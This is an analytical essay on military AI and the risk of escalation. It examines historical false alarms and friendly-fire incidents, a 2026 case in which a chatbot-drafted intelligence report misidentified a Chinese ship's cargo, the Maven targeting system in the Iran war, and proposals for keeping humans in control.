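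### Petrov's judgement in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The computer reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. At first, Petrov had no second sensor to check it against. Relations between the two countries were tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that month, killing 269 people.

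Soviet ground radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, several minutes later. Operators found no exhaust flame in the satellite images, but the light was poor. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. In interviews years later, he said he had doubted the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and had distrusted a system rushed into service. He also said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. The radars detected no missiles, and investigators concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

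Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it. He had no authority to launch a nuclear attack, though he is often described as the man who refused to. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation before responding. The story depends heavily on the memories of Petrov and a retired general, because the Soviet records remain closed. Petrov's report probably spared his superiors some dangerous minutes, but there isn't enough evidence to say that it prevented a war.

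Petrov compared the warning with what he knew about how a nuclear war would probably begin, which the computer could not do. His reasoning would have failed if the United States had planned a small first strike against the Soviet leadership.

### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off, about half an hour late, from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport with both military and civilian traffic. The crew of the Vincennes mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

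Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which compared the crew's memories with the ship's own recordings. His team found that Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The crew tried several checks in that time:

- An operator read the aircraft's transponder, a device that replies to radar with a code, and reported a military code. The recordings show only a civilian code from the airliner. Investigators thought his equipment had probably picked up a military aircraft still on the ground.
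- A crew member looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it.
- The ship radioed repeated warnings. Most went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and its pilots may not have realised that the others were meant for them.
- Men in the control room told Rogers that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, while the recordings show that it was climbing.

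The Navy's record supports a narrower claim than Kahn and colleagues' account that the crew rejected the system's correct identification. The ship's combat system recorded the correct altitude and transponder code, but it did not identify the aircraft to Rogers as civilian. The crew had to combine the data themselves, and Fogarty's team concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted their interpretation. More time might have exposed the error, but the crew also misread figures already on their screens.

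Iran's government called the attack deliberate. It did not respond with a wider war against the United States, and about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. Some historians think Iranian leaders took the shooting as a sign that the United States was about to join the war openly on Iraq's side. Such a misreading of an accident may have helped to end the war, but Iran was already losing on land, so nobody can say how much it mattered.

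### Patriots and jets

The Patriot air-defence batteries that American forces took to Iraq in 2003 could classify targets by themselves. On 23 March, one battery's software classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the battery's crew believed they were the target. According to the British board of inquiry, they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the aircraft's transponder but got no reply, probably because the transponder had failed, and they fired, killing both airmen.

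Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) recounts that an officer had ordered the launchers to be made ready but had not ordered anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that the crews had learned to trust the software, and that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while Patriots had engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. Even a very low rate of misclassification is dangerous when almost everything in the sky is friendly, for the same reason that most of Arvia's alarms were false. The panel recommended giving operators more control. But people had made the decision to fire on the Tornado, killing its crew, and more control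 helps only if operators have something besides the classification to judge by.

Another American cruiser made a similar mistake on the night of 22 December 2024, while defending an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against Houthi forces from Yemen. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains, from a Navy investigation, that the USS Gettysburg mistook a returning American jet for an anti-ship missile like others fired that day. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* adds that the cruiser fired at two jets within about a minute. The first missile hit its target, whose crew ejected, and the second passed just behind the other jet.

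Correct information reached the strike group. A legal officer noticed friendly markings on a contact that others were treating as a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the officer in charge of the watch took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. The ship did not fire again, so a faster order would not have saved the first jet. But if the ship had kept firing, more people could have died before the order came.

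New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reported that a Kuwaiti Patriot was generally believed to be responsible for the incident, while anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. An investigation was still under way, and if a pilot fired the shot, the incident may offer no evidence about automation.

### The Chinese ship

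In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East circulated across the US military. The report identified the ship's cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article published on 18 September. The article relies on unnamed sources.

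Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives the fullest summary of what those people said. The original intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii and concerned the ship's manifest, which lists its cargo. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess it. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and misidentified the cargo.

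The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went to military officials. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found that a chatbot had produced the conclusion, and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

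Four sources said that the military moved to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Some retellings, including The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, attribute all three details to all four sources. The best-known quotations, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", come from one person according to Israel National News and from two according to The Indian Express.

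Other outlets exaggerated the story. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* described the war that almost started as World War III. The headline of TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* described the ship as carrying "nuclear arms", although the false report was about components.

### How the error got so far

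The second use of AI may have done more harm than its modest purpose suggests. It gathered no new evidence, but it made the chatbot's answer look like a document that, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. A commander normally has good reason to trust such a report, because an analyst is supposed to have weighed the sources before writing it.

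Automation bias is a poor description of what the commanders did. Officials apparently discovered the chatbot's role only when they examined the report, so those who had acted on it earlier could not have knowingly deferred to a machine. If anyone showed automation bias, it was the analyst. Training commanders to question AI would not have helped much if nobody had told them AI was involved.

The accounts describe time pressure on the people writing reports, and none says that commanders were short of time. Intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI pushes analysts to produce and share information faster, according to The Indian Express, and others worried that analysts were not checking the underlying material. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* quotes a source who said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." The dialogues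 mostly imagine a leader facing a short deadline, but in this case a hurried analyst may have produced a false report that then passed through a headquarters with time to check it.

Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that ordered the department to give its three million military and civilian staff leading AI models "at all classification levels". Different parts of the government use different tools, and CNN's sources said no single set of standards governs how staff verify the results. The lack of a common standard could plausibly explain why the error got through, but it doesn't prove it, because an analyst can ignore even a strict standard.

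The most important missing fact is why officials took a second look. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* says that they reviewed the original data and found inconsistencies. If every boarding operation requires such a review, a safeguard worked, although later than anyone would want. If the review happened only because one officer was sceptical, the next false report might get through. TechRadar notes that it is not known which checks the report passed before it reached the people preparing the operation.

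No one has named the ship, the date or the AI model. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, or what the cargo was. Without knowing the cargo, it is hard to judge the error. The chatbot may have mistaken pumps that have both civilian and nuclear uses for weapons components, as a human analyst might, or it may have invented an item that did not appear in any source. Engineers call the second kind of error a hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. The published facts fit either explanation, though most of the coverage assumes a hallucination.

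### What the governments said afterwards

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. A defence official later told The Daily Beast, without confirming or denying the incident, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning and remains committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations by inspectors general, who examine misconduct and failures inside government departments. In their letter, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they argue that no intelligence report should contain AI-generated errors, especially one that might lead to action against "a nuclear-armed adversary". All three sit on committees that oversee intelligence or defence, but they cite public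 reports of the ship incident, so their letter doesn't independently confirm CNN's account.

Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia also relied on published reports when they cited the ship in a letter to President Trump about his own use of chatbots. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they wrote that the incident "could have easily precipitated a war with China" and asked for a closed briefing by 11 November.

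*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, gives the reactions of Chinese scholars, not an official response. Shen Yi of Fudan University said that AI's advantages for the US military become risks when speed takes priority over verification. The article presents the incident as a reason for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, a milder reaction than one might expect to a report that American troops had nearly boarded a Chinese ship by mistake. Beijing may have reacted differently in private.

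### Whether it almost started a war

Two earlier American errors suggest what might have happened after a boarding. In 1993, the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese freighter, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks, until Saudi inspectors and American experts searched it in port and found none of the chemicals. China protested angrily, and Washington refused to apologise.

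In 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office. Its staff had used a poor method to locate the building, and the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer who doubted the target raised his concern before the attack but failed to stop it. Many Chinese people, including officials, refused to believe the bombing was an accident. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, but the two countries did not fight.

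Neither case involved a chatbot, so people can make this kind of error without one. Both suggest that a mistaken boarding would more likely have caused a severe diplomatic crisis than a war. The Maritime Executive similarly expects that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, and calls the cancelled operation "merely a misuse of resources". But an armed boarding gives both sides less time than they had during the weeks of argument over the *Yinhe*. A frightened crew might have resisted, and a nearby Chinese warship might have intervened. If CNN's sources are right, the incident is good evidence that a false AI assessment can nearly lead to military action between nuclear powers. The estimate of how close it came to war is one source's opinion.

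### What close calls can show

| Case | Time to decide | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | About 6 minutes | Contact with separate satellite and radar stations | Alarm dismissed |
| Petrov, 1983 | A few minutes | His own judgement, then radar | Alarm dismissed |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Under 4 minutes | Transponder, timetable, radio warnings | Airliner shot down |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Transponder | Jet shot down |
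| Gettysburg, 2024 | Both shots within about a minute | Friendly markings and a radio call, noticed too late | One jet shot down |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Unknown | Closer examination of the intelligence | Operation cancelled |

The cases with the shortest deadlines had the worst results, which fits the warnings about decision time, but the cases differ in other ways too. The crews who fired were in combat, believed that they or the ships around them were under attack, and could shoot without government approval. Petrov and the officers at NORAD were watching for a war that had not begun, and someone else would have had to order any attack. An accurate check could also fail when there was time to use it, as happened before the Belgrade bombing.

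The known cases are not a representative sample either, and counting them would mainly show how well governments keep secrets. People investigate an error when it kills someone or somebody talks to a reporter. Few books are written about crews that correctly hold their fire, and armed forces have good reason to keep narrow escapes secret. One of CNN's sources said similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, but did not say how many or whether anyone had acted on them.

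There is at least a partial count of missile warnings. A 1980 report by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater found that NORAD had held more than 3,700 routine conferences about possible missile launches in the previous 18 months. Only about 150 alerts were serious enough for officers to consider whether an attack might be under way, and a handful led the armed forces to raise their readiness. The November 1979 alarm looks more manageable against those totals than it does by itself, though a single failure at the last stage could have been catastrophic.

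Nobody has published such a count for AI. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. The single known near miss could mean that serious errors are rare or that most stay secret. The chatbot in the ship case may also not have been on that platform.

The benefits are even harder to count. If software correctly recognises a convoy as a repair crew and a general therefore leaves his guns where they are, there is no incident to report. An investigator could get closer to an answer by comparing how many errors reviewers found in intelligence reports written with and without AI. The news agency Report says the senators also asked for unrestricted access to any incidents that have not become public. Files on those incidents might show how often such errors reach commanders, but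 an investigator would also need the reports that turned out to be right.

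## AI targeting and planning tools in use: what observers have recorded

Most military use of AI does not result in an incident. The fullest public record of ordinary use comes from the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The records from Gaza and Ukraine are less complete. Nearly all of these records describe how quickly staff found targets, but few address whether that speed changed how governments acted toward each other.

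### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone footage. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the resulting system as a single map that combines drone and satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Software draws a yellow box around a possible target. An officer can select it, compare nearby aircraft or launchers by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result on the same screen.

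US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version in 2024. Palantir claims that the number of users doubles every six months, which would mean about 80,000 today.

In late 2024 the system gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask the system for a list of radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After an attack, the system reviews the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

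### How much time the software saves

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, made the best-known claim in a video on 11 March, reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He named no systems and said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a serving US Air Force officer, gives another figure. People familiar with a Pentagon inquiry gave Bloomberg a third, which Zee News relayed in *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

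| Task | Before | With AI | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing data at Central Command | Hours, sometimes days | Seconds | Admiral Cooper (DefenseScoop) |
| Sending threat warnings to cockpits | 20 to 30 minutes | 2 to 3 seconds | The head of Air Force special operations (The Washington Institute) |
| Preparing proposed target lists | Hours | Minutes, for much of the work | People familiar with the inquiry (Zee News) |
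| Staffing a cell for urgent targets | Over 2,000 people, Iraq, 2003 | About 20 people, exercises, 2023–24 | An assessment quoted by CSIS |

None of these figures measures how long an officer thought before approving a strike. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. At that ratio, software that did all the collecting instantly would cut a ten-hour task to 18 minutes without reducing the time spent on analysis. Cutting hours to seconds would require people to analyse less, unless the claim refers only to sorting data, which is probably what Cooper meant.

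CSIS calls the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) quotes Cooper describing the assault as nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. If Cooper is right, American forces attacked Iraq at more than half that scale without Maven, so the two comparisons must use different measures.

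The pace also fell as the campaign went on. Cooper counted 5,500 targets by 11 March, and the White House counted more than 13,000 after 38 days. That is roughly 460 targets a day in the first 12 days and fewer than 300 a day afterwards. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. The software had not become slower, so something else probably set the pace, such as the supply of weapons or worthwhile targets.

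The number of strikes per hour doesn't show how long staff spent reviewing each target either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 20 teams working in parallel would have nearly half an hour for each, and longer for any target that staff had reviewed before the war.

### The school in Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The case is the best-documented example of how hurried staff used the software.

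An early account, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), largely clears AI of blame. It cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the site had probably been on a target list compiled over decades and that reviewers would normally have checked it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They said AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, and that software comparing old and new satellite images might have detected the school.

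The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises Bloomberg's September investigation, which drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. It reports that the school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. An analyst had recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed a Revolutionary Guard facility. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

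The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People made the original mistake years before the war, and other people may have missed a chance to correct it because they assumed the software would. The West Point experiment could not test for this kind of omission.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports officials' view that Washington's order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time to finalise targets. The United States had chosen to start the war and was not responding to an attack. Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site. If the military had used the hours saved by Maven to check the site again, it would have had a better chance of noticing the football field.

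The Pentagon has not published its findings on the strike. More than 120 days afterward, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) still relied on the AP's reconstruction.

Maven also misidentifies objects. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 per cent. Engineers may have improved the software since then, but better recognition alone would not have prevented the strike on the school, because the label that misled the planners was already in the database.

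### Gaza and Ukraine

Israel used AI targeting at scale before the United States did so in Iran. Arab News lists four systems that Israeli forces reportedly used in Gaza: Habsora (also called Gospel), Lavender, Fire Factory and Where's Daddy. Together they propose targets, suggest munitions and plan the timing of attacks. Israeli analysts reportedly found up to 100 targets in a day with the software, compared with about 50 a year before they had it. Comparing a yearly total with a daily maximum exaggerates the change on a typical day.

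The Israeli outlet +972 reported that officers gave Lavender's suggestions only cursory checks. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* repeats a reported error rate of 10 per cent, which would mean that Lavender marked the wrong person one time in ten. The Israeli army disputes this account. It has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and says that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the army's records of how long officers spent on each name.

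Ukraine uses AI to relieve a bottleneck in reviewing video from the front. Yuriy Myronenko, a former deputy defence minister, told the BBC that AI analyses more than 50,000 streams each month, identifies targets and puts them on a map. He gave no error rate in that statement. A Ukrainian drone developer quoted by Livingstone says automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Soldiers who know that such software is in use hide from it, so accuracy measured before a war may not last.

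Russian forces also use AI to process data and select targets, according to Arab News. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists Russia, China and Britain among the countries using AI to modernise their targeting. There are fewer published performance figures for Russian software than for Maven, so it is hard to say whether either side in Ukraine has gained a lasting lead in speed.

### From special projects to everyday software

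Until recently, mainly specialists used these tools. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in January 2026, a month before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised a new era of American dominance through an "AI-first" strategy. The strategy also required that all staff be given AI models, and the GenAI.mil chatbot platform soon had about 16 times as many users as Maven was estimated to have.

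That difference matters for escalation. A targeting officer who sees a yellow box knows that software drew it, but when an analyst pastes a chatbot's answer into an ordinary report, the next reader may not know where it came from, as happened with the Chinese ship.

Maven is becoming permanent. In March 2026, the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make it a formal acquisition programme, and the department's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. NATO acquired its own version in 2025. Central Command has announced a joint AI task force with the United Arab Emirates, and reportedly used a Maven-like tool to help Saudi forces find Houthi targets in Yemen. A government that supplies target data to an ally may share the blame for the ally's strikes, and so become a target itself.

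### Whether faster targeting widened a war

Klare reported that many participants in the June 2026 talks in Geneva repeated the warning about speed and unintended escalation. By then, the war in Iran had spread well beyond that country.

On the first day, Iran fired on Israel and on American bases in Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, attacked Israel on 2 March, and Yemen's Houthis did so on 28 March, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). American and Saudi jets attacked militias in Iraq on 29 July, according to Goel (2026) in *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'*. The truce between the Houthis and Yemen's Saudi-backed government collapsed the same month. CBS News' *Iran says it will use all means to end U.S. blockade* reported more than 1,600 deaths in Yemen since then.

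Maven may have helped at the start. O'Connor lists Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, among the first day's targets, which US and Israeli forces struck with the system's help. But killing a country's leader is a deliberate escalation, and Iran's government would have seen it the same way if the software had been slower. Even if American staff could have prepared only 100 targets a day, they would presumably have put him near the top of the list.

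Speed could also have mattered before the war, by making it look easy to win. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory, and that the Iran war surprised them. A president who expects to win within weeks has more reason to attack. On 11 March, Trump said there was "practically nothing left to target". In late November, he said that Iran had launched more drones and missiles in the past week than at any other time in the war. Attacking because the war looked easy would be a miscalculation that a leader can make after months of thought, unlike the kind the dialogues usually describe. But Feldstein was interpreting the outcome. His remarks don't show what Trump's advisers told him about AI, and Trump could have been just as confident in American bombers.

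Faster strikes also use up a target list sooner. A government must then either stop or accept new kinds of target, such as power stations. Both options came up in July, after 13 consecutive nights of attacks. Cooper told Washington that most targets were exhausted and urged a halt, according to Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026). Trump had been considering sweeping strikes, including on energy facilities and nuclear sites, but stepped back.

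Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets* gives other reasons for the halt. Vice President JD Vance opposed a wider war, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs warned that interceptors were running low. Omani officials were in Tehran for talks that the bombing could have disrupted. American forces had also fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks and about 1,100 other cruise missiles. Replacing them could take nearly four years, so missile supply could limit strikes even if Maven proposed more targets.

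Political decisions moved much more slowly than the targeting. On 21 March, Trump gave Iran 48 hours to reopen the Strait of Hormuz or lose its energy infrastructure, then postponed the attack by five days and again by ten. He announced a two-week ceasefire on 7 April and later extended it. On 2 August, he said he had cancelled an assault because governments in the region had asked him to. Iran was also slow to decide. On 6 April, it rejected a peace plan that Israeli television had reported on 24 March.

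This is evidence against the simplest version of the warning, in which fast software leaves a head of government no time to think. Trump could wait because waiting put few American forces at risk. Iran's leaders were much less safe, having lost their supreme leader and more than 1,000 sites within a day, and any loss of decision time was probably worse for them. Iran's UN ambassador told the Security Council in November that rapid technological advances increase the risks of escalation and miscalculation, but he was arguing against the United States, not describing how his own government had decided to retaliate.

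The other wars give little sign that targeting speed led outside parties to join the fighting. Hezbollah began firing at Israel on 8 October 2023, a day after the Hamas attack, so the pace of Israel's later strikes can't explain its entry. North Korea sent troops to fight Ukraine in 2024 after signing a defence treaty with Russia. The United States refused for months to let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia, then allowed it in November 2024. Governments set and changed these limits, though software may have affected how well each side fought within them.

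### Where AI may have held violence back

The July halt shows restraint, but the published reasons for it concern politics, diplomacy and missile stocks. The evidence for a calming effect from AI is less direct.

The rapid warnings to cockpits are one example. Goel links the American bombing of Kharg Island, Iran's main oil export hub, to the deaths of six American crew members, and the strikes of 9 June to the loss of an army helicopter. If AI helps aircraft avoid being shot down, a government has fewer losses to avenge. But the same protection might make leaders more willing to send aircraft, a possibility Greece raised with the Secretary-General.

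After the Minab strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the feature had already found some anomalies, but did not say how many strikes it had stopped. Such a feature might catch an embassy listed at the wrong address, as the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was in 1999, so it could prevent a crisis with a third country as well as civilian deaths.

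Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, and so don't get them. Progress on these features may therefore be slow more because buyers haven't ordered them than because engineers can't build them. Lewis thinks the main danger is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

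### Why these wars are a poor test

The Pentagon's inspector general found that the Pentagon has classified even the goals of the Iran operation, according to *The Pentagon classified the mission statement for Operation Epic Fury* (Nieberg and Slayton, 2026). Without knowing those goals, an outsider can't tell whether a new type of target in March was an escalation or part of the original plan. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed.

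Much of the remaining evidence comes from people with a stake in how these tools are judged. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without losing rigour or judgement, but it measures neither and relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents. Cooper was praising his own campaign. The officials who blamed human error in March had reason to protect a valuable tool, and those who later blamed excessive trust in it may have wanted to protect colleagues. These accounts are still useful, particularly where the sources admit something inconvenient, such as that the 2019 note never reached the targeting database.

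The Minab strike alone can't show that Maven made targeting errors more common, because such errors have a long history. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites an American strike on an Afghan medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians. A comparison with wars fought without AI would help show whether Maven made a difference.

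In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) tried to compare civilian harm in Somalia before and after American forces introduced Maven's software there in December 2017. Shabibi found that harm increased after that date and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. But it remains secret which strikes used the software, and Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017. Either the software or the looser rules could have increased the harm.

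Even complete records from Iran or Gaza would not cover the situation that most worries participants in the dialogues. The United States and Israel could strike faster than their opponents and faced little risk to their own headquarters. In a clash between American and Chinese forces, both sides would have fast targeting, and each would know that the other could hit its radars and airfields within hours. Ukraine and Russia are more evenly matched, but Russia decided to invade before either side's software could affect that decision. A better test would be a crisis in which two well-armed governments use these tools while still hoping to avoid war.

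## Measures the dialogues propose, and the support for each

Governments can take precautions before a crisis. Those that endorsed the A Coruña text recommended voluntary steps "to reduce possible risks of misunderstanding, miscalculation, and unintended escalation". The Global Commission had earlier made five core recommendations, which RSIS lists, and governments in A Coruña adopted two of them.

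| The Commission's recommendation | In the A Coruña text | Cause of escalation it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Base military AI on international law and ethical principles | Yes | None directly |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility | Yes | Excessive trust in software |
| Agree a binding rule on human control over nuclear use | No | A launch that nobody ordered |
| Set up a permanent forum for dialogue | No | Misperception between rivals |
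| Create a central network of experts | No | Technical failure, where expertise is scarce |

The two measures that governments kept have limited relevance to war between states. A lawful strike can still widen a war, and people were responsible for every step that nearly led to the boarding of the Chinese ship. Other proposals come from researchers and from talks between Washington and Beijing, and they address different stages between a false report and an attack.

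### Human control over nuclear and other major decisions

Byung-se Yun, the Commission's chair, writes that the GC REAIM report proposes red lines on the use of AI in nuclear decisions. A binding rule on human control would guard against a launch that no person ordered. It would do less to prevent a leader from ordering a launch in response to a false attack warning from software.

According to the White House, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much larger promise. Under the White House's wording, both governments may still use AI to detect launches, sort intelligence and draft options for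 their presidents.

The statement was hard to achieve even though it contained no definitions and gave neither side a way to check the other. At talks in Switzerland earlier that year, Chinese officials had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. The two leaders probably agreed because neither wanted to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch anyway, so the statement may have changed little.

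The UN General Assembly went further in December 2025, when it demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications in a separate resolution from the one that set up the Geneva talks. These systems include the sensors and networks that warn leaders and those that carry their orders. Klare reports that many experts fear false or corrupted data could "poison" the systems and lead to a hasty launch. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

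It was surprising that France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the nuclear resolution, because in 2022 they had jointly pledged to maintain human control over actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. RSIS argues that nuclear powers don't want anyone else to set conditions on how they deploy their arsenals, which would fit all three votes. The American complaint about a "global governance regime" explains less, because Klare quotes it as the reason for opposing the companion resolution on military AI in general, which neither France nor the United Kingdom voted against. The three may also have objected to the wording of the nuclear resolution, which makes a demand of nuclear powers and refers to the total elimination of their weapons, but this is only an inference from the text.

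A promise of human control can also mean very little in practice. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system to retaliate if a first strike killed its leaders. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), a few officers in a bunker would have sent the launch order if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed. The officers would have been in control, but they would have had almost no information except what the machines reported.

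Donald Trump and Xi Jinping seemed to extend the principle beyond nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

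The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The passage Rediff quotes doesn't mention military operations, so the public evidence for a military promise comes mainly from one American official.

Even if both governments keep such a promise, it will not prevent mistakes like the one over the Chinese ship, where humans were involved throughout. The words "involved" and "major" also do little to define which decisions humans must make. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define those decisions, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

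### Second checks and slower procedures

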